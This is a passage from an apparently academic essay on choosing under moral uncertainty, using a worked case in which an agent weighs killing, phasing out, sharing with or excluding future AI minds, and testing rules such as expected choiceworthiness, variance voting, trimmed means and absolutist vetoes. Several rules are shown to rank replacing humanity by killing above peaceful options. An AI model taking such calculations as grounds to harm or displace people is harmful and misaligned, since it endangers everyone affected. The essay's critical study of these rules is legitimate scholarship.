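Share wins because it is close to the best option under every theory. It beats Fade as long as Obligation puts Fade at least four points lower, so the result does not depend on Obligation's exact scores. This matters because a ranking alone cannot justify exact scores. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* suggests that a theory might instead support a range of scores, just as Chile spans a range of latitudes.

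More disturbingly, Kill beats Keep by 26 points. An agent with only these two options and a 25% credence that Kill would be mass murder would have to order the killings. Kill would rank below Keep only if the penalty under Constraint were larger than 204.

How large that penalty is depends on whether it grows with the number of victims. MacAskill and colleagues mention theories on which violating rights is wrong, everything else is permissible, and all wrong acts are almost equally serious. On such a theory, killing eight billion people would carry roughly the same penalty as killing one. This is hard to believe, since Constraint would then give someone who had decided to commit one murder almost no reason not to commit more.

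If rights belong to individuals, it makes more sense to count a separate wrong for each victim. But then a penalty of −100 for killing everyone comes to only one eighty-millionth of a point per person. If the penalty for one murder were a whole point, the penalty for killing everyone would be eight billion points, and Kill would come last by an enormous margin.

Which figure is reasonable depends on what a point is worth. Suppose the AI future would contain eight trillion more good lives than the human one, so that a point on the Impartial scale equals 80 billion lives. A penalty of one eighty-millionth of a point then equates one killing with the loss of 1,000 good lives. This is a demanding constraint by ordinary standards, because it would forbid the official from executing one man even to save 900.

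### How large stakes swamp the penalty

The penalty matters less if the future is bigger than assumed here. Multiplying every Impartial score by *k* and leaving the other scores unchanged gives totals of 60*k* − 34 for Kill, 59.994*k* − 7.5 for Fade and 59.4*k* − 0.15 for Share, while Keep stays at 0.

| Option | *k* = 1 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 26 | 5,966 | **599,966** |
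| Fade | 52.5 | **5,991.9** | 599,932.5 |
| Share | **59.25** | 5,939.9 | 593,999.9 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fade overtakes Share once *k* passes about 12.4, because the loss from leaving humans 1% of resources under Share then outweighs the wrongness of Fade under Obligation. Kill overtakes Fade once *k* passes about 4,417, because the loss from the small delay while the last human generation lives out its life then outweighs the wrong of killing that generation, even after the agent discounts the delay to 60% and the killing to 25%.

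If a killing is as bad as the loss of 1,000 good lives, Fade would overtake Share once replacement gained about 99 trillion lives, and Kill would overtake Fade at about 35 quadrillion. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that even a one-in-ten chance of lasting as long as a typical mammal species gives humanity 10 to 20 trillion expected future people, and that any real chance of spreading beyond Earth would make the number much higher. Supporters of succession often have that larger future in mind, and at that scale a finite constraint could not prevent Kill from ranking highest.

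Philosophers call this swamping. MacAskill and colleagues do not think it counts against a comparison between theories. They argue that if more is at stake on one moral theory than on another, it should have more influence. Before the first atomic test, for example, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists did the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any sensible decision about the test, but nobody would have concluded that the end of the world must be less bad than it seemed.

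This seems right when we know how the stakes compare. We knew that for Teller's hypothesis, because everyone could agree how bad it would be to lose the planet. In the worked case, the agent has to work out how much weight to give future happiness against present murder, and the decision depends on that weighting.

### Finding the exchange rate

Impartial does not determine *k* by itself, because scores from 0 to 100,000 would describe it just as well as scores from 0 to 100. Without a common unit, averaging across theories makes no more sense than averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius, an example from *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*.

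One approach is to compare theories using a value they agree on. A utilitarian who counts only humans and one who counts every sentient creature can agree about the value of a human life, so that value can serve as a shared unit. The same would be true of two utilitarians who disagreed only about whether AI minds count. Impartial and Constraint can also agree that saving a life is good when it violates no one's rights. The figure of 1,000 lives per killing relied on this kind of agreement.

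The method can give inconsistent answers. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one person could set the exchange rate between the two views, but that rate would depend on the person's age. Suppose each person saved would live nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Saving a 16-year-old is worth 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale. Saving a 64-year-old is still worth 9 on the first scale but only about 0.54 on the second. A prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in one case and about 17 in the other.

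A believer in Constraint has a similar problem. She might think that saving 1,000 people from death could justify one killing, but that it would take a million new happy lives to justify the same killing, or that no number would be enough. Kill rescues nobody, so the figure for new lives is the relevant one, and we are much less sure of it than of the figure for rescue.

The agent might do better with some credence in a mixed theory on which rights and total value both matter. Such a theory needs an exchange rate between the two, which the agent can use to compare Constraint with Impartial. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who does this with pleasure and achievement, and someone else who thinks the two could never be compared even if both were valuable. They consider both people's beliefs reasonable. Tarsney's version of the approach assumes that a given kind of reason has the same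 strength in different theories unless something explains a difference. MacAskill and colleagues object that a sceptic about comparisons would not accept this.

They prefer a universal scale, which they explain by analogy with mass. Many philosophers think that everything in the universe could have been twice as massive, with the ratios between objects' masses unchanged. If so, mass is more than a set of ratios. Choiceworthiness might work the same way, so that two theories could rank every option alike and agree about every ratio, yet differ in how much is at stake.

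To make this plausible, they imagine someone who values her family's welfare more than that of strangers and then comes to value everyone's equally. She might decide that family ties add nothing, so her relatives matter less than she thought, or that everyone is family, so strangers matter more. If she were certain of either view, she would have reason to do the same things. But it would be fitting to feel disappointed if she came to hold the first view, and to feel a new connection to strangers if she came to hold the second. The example is a good reason to think that the size of the stakes is a real feature of a moral view.

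It does not determine what *k* is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest spreading our credence over versions of a theory with different stakes, but this makes swamping more likely. Because the MEC totals are linear in *k*, only its average matters. Someone who is 95% confident that *k* is 1, and gives 5% credence to its being 100,000, has an average of about 5,001. That is enough for Kill to win, even though Share is the best option if *k* is 1.

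### Giving each theory equal influence

If there is no fact about how the theories compare, the agent can look for a fair way to combine them. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best available option as equally good, and each theory's worst as equally bad. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gives Share a total of 0.99, Fade 0.87, Kill 0.60 and Keep 0.40. The value of *k* no longer matters, because it only changes the scale of Impartial's scores, and we now rescale every theory's scores to the same range.

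MacAskill and colleagues think that equal ranges give too much power to theories that sort nearly everything into two categories. They imagine someone with a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. If we set the ranges equal across all possible choices, one lie is as bad on the first theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the second. It would then be wrong for her to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

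Their own proposal, variance voting, gives every theory's scores the same variance. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The agent subtracts each theory's mean from its scores and divides the results by its standard deviation. Constraint's scores have a mean of −25 and a standard deviation of about 43.3, so Kill becomes −1.73 and the other three options become 0.58. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this gives theories equal influence, because it puts each one equally far from a theory that scores all the options equally. They add that a small increase in credence then improves the expected result by the same amount, whichever theory receives it.

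In the worked case, with the four options weighted equally, variance voting gives Share 0.63, Fade 0.37, Kill −0.26 and Keep −0.74, whatever the value of *k*. It therefore solves the swamping problem, at least while all four options are available.

It does so by ignoring the size of the stakes on every side. Constraint would have the same influence if its penalty for Kill were −100 billion, or if Kill involved only one lie and the theory prohibited lying. If the agent could choose only between Kill and Keep, each theory's weight would equal its credence, and Kill would win by 60% to 40%. People who worry that Impartial will overwhelm a prohibition on killing may dislike that this method also ignores the gravity of killing everyone.

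These results come from normalising within a menu, which means adjusting the scores using only the available options. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that we then cannot say that some decisions matter more on one theory than on another. Normalising this way also makes the best choice depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the AI minds already exist, so Keep is no longer possible.

| Option | All four options | Without Keep |
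|---|---|---|
| Kill | −0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fade | 0.37 | **0.52** |
| Share | **0.63** | −0.46 |
| Keep | −0.74 | – |

Removing Keep, the lowest-ranked option, moves Share from first place to last, below Kill. When Keep was included, Impartial's three other scores were close together at the top. Without it, all of Impartial's influence comes from the one-point difference between Kill and Share. Equalising ranges also reverses the order, while plain MEC at *k* = 1 still chooses Share.

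MacAskill and colleagues accept that their method can produce reversals like this. They reply that we shouldn't assume someone could exploit an agent who uses the method by offering the right series of trades. They also argue that inconsistent comparisons are harmless here, because variance voting is meant for theories that have no true comparison for it to measure. But even if nobody can exploit the agent, the loss of Keep gives the agent no reason to think that Share has become worse than Kill.

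Considering every conceivable option, not just those on the menu, would avoid the reversal. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this because nobody could work out the average choiceworthiness of everything anyone could ever do. They do fix a smaller problem, where splitting one option into two near-identical versions changes the variance. They give each option a size, so that two ways of carrying out Kill together count for as much as Kill did before. The sizes must add up to 1, but someone still has to choose them.

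### A permission to favour humans

So far, Obligation has meant a duty to put humanity first. Many people would make the weaker claim that humans may put humanity first but don't have to. Someone with this view thinks Share would be generous and Keep acceptable.

MEC has no good way to represent such a view. If the agent scores Keep above Share, the permission to keep the resources becomes a duty, and if she scores Share above Keep, the view becomes a reason to give them away. Equal scores seem more faithful to the view, but then it has no effect on the choice, and even the slightest credence in Impartial is enough to favour Share. Kaczmarek and Lloyd set out these three possibilities in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, for someone who could sacrifice her legs to save five strangers from a runaway trolley. In each, barring ties, MEC permits only one choice,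 however confident she is that morality leaves the choice to her.

They conclude that choiceworthiness needs two numbers. A reason's requiring strength is how far it goes towards making an act obligatory, and its justifying strength is how far it goes towards making the act permissible. A right over your own body can be a pure justifier, because it can justify refusing a sacrifice without obliging you to refuse.

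Lazar draws a similar distinction, and his examples show why a single number can't capture the strength of each reason. I may turn a trolley away from ten people even if it will kill two, and I may save my son instead of ten strangers, but I may not save my son by turning a trolley onto two people. If each reason had a single weight, saving my son would outweigh saving ten, and saving ten would outweigh killing two, so I would be allowed to kill two people to save him. Similarly, humans might be free to keep resources that would do more good elsewhere without being free to kill AI minds for the sake of their own kind.

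Kaczmarek and Lloyd therefore replace MEC with a rule they call the Expected Balance of Reasons. An option is appropriate if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as every alternative's expected requiring strength. In the trolley case, saving the five has a requiring strength of 5. Refusing has a justifying strength of 10 on the permissive view and 0.5 on a demanding utilitarian one. If she splits her credence equally between the two views, refusing has an expected justifying strength of 5.25, which is greater than 5, so she may refuse. With eight people on the track, she must make the sacrifice.

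The rule can handle a permission to favour humanity. Suppose the agent must choose between Share and Keep, and has 15% credence in a mere permission instead of in Obligation. On this view, as on Impartial, there is a reason of strength 99 to choose Share, but humans may keep the world for themselves. The expected requiring strength of Share is (0.6 + 0.15) × 99, or 74.25. For Keep to be appropriate, the permission needs a justifying strength of 495, five times what it would need if the agent were certain of it. If *k* rises, the permission must become stronger in proportion, so large stakes can outweigh it just as they outweigh a penalty.

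Kaczmarek and Lloyd admit that their rule can also be too permissive. In one of their examples, someone is 99.9% confident in a theory on which an act is seriously wrong and nothing justifies it. The act is still appropriate because they have 0.1% credence in a theory on which there is an enormous justifying reason for it. Kaczmarek and Lloyd note that, on one existing view of population ethics, the reasons to create happy people are of this kind, since they can justify what we do but never require it. For someone certain of that view, the happiness of possible AI minds could never make it wrong to choose Keep. But if the justifying reason to create those minds were large enough, even a small credence in the view could make Kill appropriate.

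## Whether any credence in an absolute constraint vetoes replacement

A large enough future outweighs any finite penalty for killing. People who think it wrong to kill the innocent whatever the benefits can reply that no finite penalty is suitable, and that Kill should score minus infinity under Constraint. Multiplying minus infinity by any credence above zero, whether a quarter or a trillionth, still gives minus infinity, so nothing that Impartial adds for the happiness of AI minds can make a difference. Kill therefore comes last, even for someone almost certain that Constraint is false.

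The trouble with this veto argument is that the same reasoning works for every absolute prohibition, including ones that few people accept. Its appeal is that it would stop anyone with the slightest doubt about Impartial from ordering the killings. Constraint still permits Fade and Share, which both leave AI minds with nearly everything, so the veto rules out less than it may seem to.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a case called Doug's Lie. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which he should obviously lie, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If a lie scores minus infinity on the absolutist theory, Doug must let the ten people die, even if his credence in that theory were one in a billion. This is fanaticism, in which a very improbable theory or outcome controls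 a decision because its stakes are enormous.

Unlike Doug, the agent in the worked case has a 25% credence that killing eight billion people would be absolutely wrong, and refusing to do it for that reason hardly seems fanatical. But the veto argument would give the same answer at any credence above zero. A better rule would give great weight to a 25% credence without letting a one-in-a-billion credence settle the decision.

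### Accepting the veto or denying the credence

The philosopher Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem in 2006, offered two responses, which MacAskill and colleagues quote and reject. One is to accept the counterintuitive conclusion. The other is to criticise Doug for taking the absolutist theory seriously. If his credence in it were zero, or infinitesimal (smaller than any ordinary positive number), he would be free to lie.

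MacAskill and colleagues object to giving absolutism zero credence, because that normally means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind. It is easy to imagine such evidence, since all our intellectual peers might come to believe absolutism after long reflection, or God might announce it. Infinitesimal credences don't fit standard probability theory, which uses real numbers, and they also seem overconfident given that Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe were absolutists, at least on some interpretations. The objection is stronger still for killing, because many people who would lie to save a life suspect that murder is never right.

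Accepting the conclusion is counterintuitive, but a worse problem is that in any realistic version of the case, Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong. Telling the truth then scores minus infinity as well, so he has no reason to prefer it.

All four options in the worked case face the same difficulty. Someone might have a tiny credence that humanity must never let itself die out, which would give Fade a score of minus infinity. She might have another tiny credence that we must create the best future we can, which would give Share and Keep the same score. If she also has some credence in a theory on which Kill is infinitely right, Kill's total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

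Even ordinary moral theories can have infinite stakes. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) points out that a utilitarian who simply adds up well-being must regard a world of infinitely many happy beings as infinitely good. An agent who thought that AI minds might go on multiplying forever would therefore have an infinite score on Impartial's side too. MacAskill and colleagues admit that if nothing can be done about such cases, the problem "simply breaks MEC".

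One repair is to subtract each option's probability of an infinitely bad result from its probability of an infinitely good one, then choose the option with the highest difference. Baker imagines a choice between a guaranteed, astronomically large but finite good and a gamble that will almost certainly cause enormous suffering but has a tiny chance of infinite good and an even tinier chance of infinite harm. The rule selects the gamble, because under it finite values don't count when infinite ones are possible.

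Another repair replaces ordinary infinity with a surreal number, ω, which is larger than every finite number but follows more familiar arithmetic: half of ω is less than ω, and ω minus ω is zero. If the agent has 25% credence that Kill scores −ω and 1% credence that it scores +ω, the total is −0.24ω, and Kill is ruled out. But only the absolute theories affect this result, despite the agent's 60% credence in Impartial. If an argument raised her credence in an absolute duty to kill and replace us to 26%, Kill would rank first. Baker concludes that surreal numbers prevent the undefined totals but don't remove the fanaticism.

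He also describes how someone who accepted fanaticism would live. Her most urgent question would always be which of the highest-stakes theories is most plausible. Pursuing it would lead her to consider larger and larger infinities and to study comparative religion and mysticism, and she would then have to live by whatever she found.

### Doug's Lie with two tiers of value

We can also represent an absolute constraint without infinity, by giving each option a pair of numbers in which the second only breaks ties. On Doug's absolutist theory, lying scores (−1, 10), for one lie told and ten lives saved, and doing nothing scores (0, 0). Since −1 is less than 0, the theory ranks lying below doing nothing, however many lives the lie would save.

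Scoring options with pairs of numbers doesn't by itself remove the veto. If utilitarianism's scores all go in the second position, any credence in absolutism makes the first number for lying negative, so Doug must still refuse to lie. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that utilitarianism's scores could go in either position, depending on what the two theories have in common.

If saving a life matters equally on both theories, utilitarian scores belong in the lower tier, where the absolutist puts saving ten lives. If avoiding a lie matters equally on both theories instead, a lie is a loss of one upper-tier unit on each. Utilitarians think saving ten people matters far more than avoiding a lie, so saving them must then be worth many upper-tier units on their theory. The table shows how MacAskill and colleagues score lying. Telling the truth scores zero in both tiers on every theory.

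| Theory | Upper tier | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-tier utilitarianism | 0 | 9.9 |
| Upper-tier utilitarianism | 99 | 0 |
| Absolutism | −1 | 10 |

Doug should lie if his credence in upper-tier utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. If he has 1% credence in absolutism, he needs only about 0.01% credence in upper-tier utilitarianism. At exactly 1/99, the options tie in the upper tier, and the lives in the lower tier break the tie in favour of lying.

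The book's figures are slightly inconsistent. It first values ten lives at 10 and sets the lie's disvalue at 0.01, for a net gain of 9.99. That is 999 times the lie's disvalue, so lying should score 999 under upper-tier utilitarianism, and Doug would need only 1/999 as much credence in it. The table's 9.9 and 99 would be right if the lie's disvalue were 0.1. The slip doesn't affect the argument, and correcting it makes the veto even easier to overcome.

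To apply the method to Kill, we need to know how large a loss the killings are on Impartial's scale. Suppose they lower Kill's score by 0.001 points, a loss already included in its score of 100. If the killings matter equally under Impartial and Constraint, that loss equals one upper-tier unit, so every Impartial score is multiplied by 1,000. Impartial's upper-tier scores are then 100,000 for Kill, 99,990 for Fade, 99,000 for Share and 0 for Keep. Constraint's upper-tier scores are −1 for Kill and 0 for the other options. Obligation's scores stay in the lower tier.

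Let *q* be the part of the agent's 60% credence in Impartial that goes to the upper-tier version. Kill's upper-tier total is 100,000*q* − 0.25, and Fade's is 99,990*q*.

| Credence in upper-tier Impartial (*q*) | Best option |
|---|---|
| Zero | Share |
| Above zero but below 2.5% | Fade |
| Above 2.5% | Kill |

If Kill and Keep were the only options, a *q* of just 0.00025% would be enough for Kill to win.

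The middle row of the table shows a problem that doesn't arise for Doug, who has only two options and two kinds of theory. In stopping one improbable theory from controlling the decision, the method lets another control it. Upper-tier Impartial favours Fade over Share, and nothing else in the upper tier distinguishes them. Since Obligation's scores count only in a tie, even the smallest credence in upper-tier Impartial makes Obligation irrelevant.

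The credence that upper-tier Impartial deserves is therefore important. MacAskill and colleagues find the lower-tier comparison more intuitive, but recommend some credence in both because they are not certain. Elsewhere in the book, they distinguish a utilitarianism without rights from one in which people have rights not to be killed and equally strong rights to be saved. The version with rights helps explain how saving lives could belong in the upper tier. This makes good sense in Doug's case, since the ten people would have a right to his help.

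It makes much less sense for Kill, which rescues nobody. Even if everyone has a right to be saved, it doesn't follow that possible AI minds have a right to be created. For this reason, the agent could reasonably keep *q* well below 2.5%, and Kill would then lose to Fade. But the argument against zero credences applies here too, so she can't easily return to Share.

MacAskill and colleagues also suggest treating absolutism as only a ranking of options, which would leave no penalty to multiply by our credence in it. Their main reply, however, is that fanaticism also arises outside moral uncertainty. For example, we can't be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, and whatever solves that problem will probably solve Doug's. Decision theorists have several proposals, some of which began as attempts to explain how absolutists should deal with ordinary risk.

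### Capping the value of everything else

Absolutists need an account of risk because almost any act might kill someone. The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach explains in *Morality, Uncertainty* that if a constraint forbids every risk of violating it, we can do nothing. If it forbids only acts that are sure to violate it, it almost never applies. The two-tier approach avoids both extremes by requiring us to minimise expected wrongdoing, but even a tiny difference in risk then takes priority over any amount of good. If Share were one chance in a billion more likely than Keep to involve killing an innocent person, we would have to choose Keep, however good the AI future might be.

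A cap on the value of other goods gives a more moderate result. In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) start from the thought that we should save one life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, and ask what follows when the rescue might fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their paper and D. Black's *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020) show how an ordinary finite scale can represent an absolute priority. Each extra benefit adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a limit it never passes. If the value of saving lives can't exceed 100 and killing an innocent person scores −1,000, saving any number of lives couldn't justify an act that is certain to kill someone. But we could take up to a 10% risk of killing someone if enough lives were at stake.

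We can use the same numbers for moral uncertainty. Suppose Kill is worth −1,000 if Constraint is true and 100 if Impartial is true, while Keep is worth 0 either way. If an agent has credence *c* in Constraint and the rest in Impartial, Kill's total is −1,000*c* + 100(1 − *c*), so Constraint vetoes Kill only if *c* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. (If Kill's score under Constraint also included the good it does, that score would be −900 and the threshold would be 10%.) For the agent with 25% credence in Constraint, Kill's total is −190 even before counting Obligation, so she would choose Keep. For someone with 5% credence in Constraint and 95% in Impartial, the total is 45, so they would choose Kill.

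The threshold is much lower when there is a peaceful route to nearly the same future. Kill is only 0.01 better than Fade on Impartial's scale, so a credence in Constraint of about one in 100,000 is enough to make Fade the better choice. This seems sensible, because we should need less confidence that killing people is wrong when the advantage of killing them is smaller.

It is harder to explain why benefits should be worth less as they accumulate. Saving a third person doesn't seem less important because we have already saved two. Lee-Stronach answers that the moral value of doing good can depend on whether we do wrong to achieve it. If someone tortures a child to make everyone else happy, he thinks this beneficence has little or no moral value. He links the idea to Kant's view that a good will is the condition of every other good. Similarly, a believer in Constraint could say that the happiness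 of AI minds gives us little or no reason to act if we must kill everyone to produce it.

That is a plausible way to understand Constraint, but an impartialist would reject it, because AI minds can be just as happy whatever someone did to create them. The calculation with the 1/11 threshold capped Impartial's scores as well as Constraint's. Impartialists have no reason to accept a cap on their scores, and without one a large enough future would outweigh −1,000 just as it outweighed −100. Baker points out more generally that caps don't prevent fanaticism if the agent has any credence in an uncapped theory.

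The agent could instead leave the theories unchanged and cap the effect of their scores on her decision. In Baker's illustration, she replaces each score *x* with 100 × tanh(*x*/100), which hardly changes small scores but levels off at 100 and −100. Suppose she has 99.999% credence in a moderate theory that scores the first option at 10 and the second at 5, and 0.001% credence in a fanatical theory that scores the first at 5 and the second at 1,000,000. Plain MEC favors the fanatical theory's option, by about 15 to 10. After the conversion, it favors the moderate theory's option, by about 10 to 5.

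In the worked case, suppose Impartial's scores are 10,000 times larger than in the original table and Constraint's penalty for Kill is infinite. The conversion turns the penalty into −100 and Impartial's scores for Kill, Fade and Share into almost 100. With Obligation's earlier scores converted the same way, Share gets 59.9, Fade 53.1, Kill 26.9 and Keep 0.

Share wins again, and neither the infinite penalty nor the enormous future determines the result. But Kill still beats Keep, because once both theories reach their limits, 60% credence outweighs 25%. The agent could prevent this by moving the limit for wrongs below −100, but then she must decide how far, which is the same problem as choosing a penalty.

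Baker objects that this proposal hides large differences in stakes near the limits. Suppose an agent has 49% credence in a theory that values one option at 100,000, and 51% credence in a theory that values another option at 10,000. Both scores become 100, so she chooses the second option, which has a tenth as much at stake. Baker also objects that she should be unsure whether to cap her scores at all. If she has some credence in plain MEC and tries to take that doubt into account, infinite stakes re-enter the calculation through plain MEC.

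She could escape this by insisting that the correct decision theory applies to her whether or not she believes it, so her doubts about it don't matter. Baker thinks this possibility deserves further work. But it would be awkward for a defender of MEC to hold that doubts about morality should affect our choices while doubts about decision theory should not.

### Ignoring small credences

If the veto is absurd only when the credence behind it is tiny, perhaps we should ignore tiny credences. Lee-Stronach (2020), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends lexical priorities against the charge that they give unacceptable advice about risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he combines a two-tier scale with the neglect of sufficiently small probabilities. Neglecting small probabilities is a common strategy. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls it discounting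 and lists discussions of how it could help absolutists, going back to Shelly Kagan's in 1989.

Suppose the agent ignores every theory in which her credence is below 1%. Constraint, at 25%, keeps its full lexical force and rules out Kill. If her credence in upper-tier Impartial is 0.5%, she ignores it, so Obligation counts again and Share beats Fade. This is probably the most attractive set of verdicts any version of the veto can offer.

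But they depend on a sharp cut-off that is hard to justify. Someone with 1.1% credence in Constraint must refuse Kill whatever the consequences, while someone with 0.9% must give the wrongness of the killings no weight. Lazar's objection to thresholds applies too, since Constraint would lose all weight if we split it finely enough.

A more basic objection is that small chances add up. Lee-Stronach describes a policy under which, every week, we run a small risk of causing an innocent child to live in torture. Each week's risk is permissible because it falls below the threshold, but the combined risk eventually exceeds it. We then have to condemn the whole series while approving every step. A society could face the same problem if it made many small decisions about AI, each with only a slight chance of violating an absolute constraint.

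Baker adds that someone who ignores tiny probabilities would see a free penny in a lottery that almost certainly pays a penny but has a tiny chance of doom. Ignoring tiny probabilities can also make us indifferent between two options that differ only in that one has a slightly higher chance of being gravely wrong. That can't be right, because we lose nothing by choosing the safer one.

Other ways of reducing the influence of small probabilities don't help much. Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows a cautious person to give a probability less weight, for example by squaring it. A 1% credence then counts as 0.01%, but 0.01% of minus infinity is still minus infinity.

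Defenders of knowledge-first decision theory say that we may ignore possibilities we know to be false, even if we have some credence in them. This works well in the case of a stranger who promises astronomical rewards for our wallet, since we plausibly know that he is lying. Baker replies that we don't know every absolutist moral theory to be false. That seems right, and few people would claim to know that it is sometimes permissible to kill innocent people for the sake of happier ones.

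### Leaving out the extreme scores

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical definition of fanaticism, which so far has been defined only informally. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, for any group of moral theories and any set of options, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that take over the decision, where *k* is below one half. The added theories take over if the rule's ranking of the options matches the one they would give by themselves and differs from the one the original theories would have given. The paper calls a rule Pascalian if this is possible however small *k* is.

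They prove that MEC is Pascalian. So is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst score under any theory is highest. They illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. One room contains a person who has collapsed. The other has four registered residents, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home, so the expected number of people there is two. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the residents' room −1 and the other room −2. It has 1% credence in a duty-based theory that scores the residents' room −10,000 and the other room −1,000. Under MEC, the robot goes to the person who has collapsed because of that 1% credence.

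Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives, the trimmed mean and the median. To find an option's trimmed mean, we put its scores in order, drop theories with a total credence of up to *k* from each end, and average the rest. Theories with a total credence of *k* or less then can't determine the choice on their own. An option's median is its middle score, with at most half of our credence above it and at most half below. Szabo and colleagues prove that choosing the option with the highest median is not fanatical at any level.

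Their results cover only finite scores, so suppose Constraint's penalty for Kill is a billion points and the other scores are the same as under plain MEC. In the averages below, the remaining credences are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Rule | Kill | Fade | Share | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim less than 15% | Below −200 million | 52.5 | **59.25** | 0 |
| Trim 15% to just under 25% | Below −200 million | **70.6** | 69.9 | 0 |
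| Trim 25% to just under 40% | 68 | **70.6** | 69.9 | 0 |
| Trim 40% or more, or use the median | **100** | 99.99 | 99 | 0 |

Trimming 15% removes Obligation's objection to Fade, and trimming 25% removes Constraint's objection to Kill. Choosing the option with the highest median score leads to Kill, because Impartial has 60% of the agent's credence and so determines the median by itself. Szabo and colleagues accept that ignoring every other theory in such cases may be a serious drawback of avoiding fanaticism this way. They suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise, and leave the right amount for future work.

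Their definition also helps separate two complaints about the veto. They don't say where low credence ends, so someone who thinks 25% is not low can trim 10% from each end and let Constraint rule out Kill without being fanatical in any worrying sense. If her credence in Constraint were one in a billion, it would be trimmed away and could not rule out Kill. The agent's case seemed to need roughly this treatment, but trimming still requires a cut-off, and a small change in her credences could move a theory across it.

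The follow-up paper *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) lets credences vary with the situation. A robot with little time to calculate, for instance, might give less weight to a utilitarian score that depends on a doubtful forecast. Similarly, an agent could give Impartial less credence when an option's effects are hard to predict. Fanaticism remains a problem, because an adjustment can shrink a credence but never reduce it to zero, and an infinite penalty multiplied by any credence above zero is still infinite.

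The adjustments can also lead the agent to choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In one example, two theories both rate the left room above the right, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3. After the weights are adjusted differently for each room, the left room averages 2.2 and the right room 2.61, so the robot chooses the right room. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a mistake. But if every theory the agent finds credible ranked Share above Kill, it would be hard to defend choosing Kill because of an adjustment to the weights.

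Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, thinks these difficulties come from asking how much value a theory assigns to each option. He proposes that the agent instead ask how much she would want the option if she supposed the theory to be true. This works even for the Ten Commandments, which forbid acts without scoring them. It also avoids the veto if her desires are finite. If she supposes that Kill is absolutely wrong, she might be horrified by it and want very badly to avoid it, but not infinitely more than she wants anything else.

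Makins treats the choice as a matter of practical rationality, in which people balance their moral commitments against other things they care about. That may be reasonable for someone deciding whether to take a job or give to charity. But in Kill, it makes the protection that eight billion people get from Constraint depend on how much the agent cares about not murdering them.

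## Using rankings only: the Borda rule and its rivals

All these rules need some measure of how bad Kill is under Constraint, whether a finite penalty, minus infinity or the strength of the agent's own horror, but there may be no such measure. People can be sure that murder is worse than lying without knowing how much worse. In that case, the agent could use only the order in which each theory ranks the options.

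### Why a theory might only rank

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics is merely ordinal. For Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they don't think it makes sense to ask, even roughly, whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help.

A utilitarian can answer such questions by considering gambles. If saving Ann for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving both Bob and Carol, then saving a second life adds as much value as saving the first. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this method produces a complete scale if the ranking of gambles obeys a few axioms.

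One of these axioms, continuity, requires that for any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Kant's ethics seems to violate this axiom. If even the smallest chance of committing murder is worse than telling a lie, then no gamble between an innocent act and a murder is exactly as bad as a lie.

Even so, such a theory may do more than rank options. The two-tier scores for absolute constraints break the same axiom but can still record how many people someone kills. Many believers in rights would say that eight billion murders are far worse than one, so their view contains more than a ranking. But Constraint, as the worked case defines it, only separates the forbidden option from the permitted ones, and Obligation only puts the four options in order, so a rule for rankings can use both as they are.

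### Moral theories as voters

A ballot can show which candidates a voter prefers without showing by how much. MacAskill and colleagues therefore compare the agent's problem to an election in which the theories are the voters and the options are the candidates. Unlike in most elections, each vote is weighted by the agent's credence in the theory.

Voters sometimes lie about their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival last to help their favourite. This problem doesn't arise when moral theories take the place of voters, because the agent already knows how each theory ranks the options.

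She still has to choose a voting system. She might follow the theory she finds most credible, or pick the option most likely to be best. MacAskill and colleagues reject both rules because of a case called Judge. Julia, a judge, is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she convicts him, the crowd will go home. If she orders a retrial, he will go free later, when a riot is much less likely.

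| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| Duty-based theory | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

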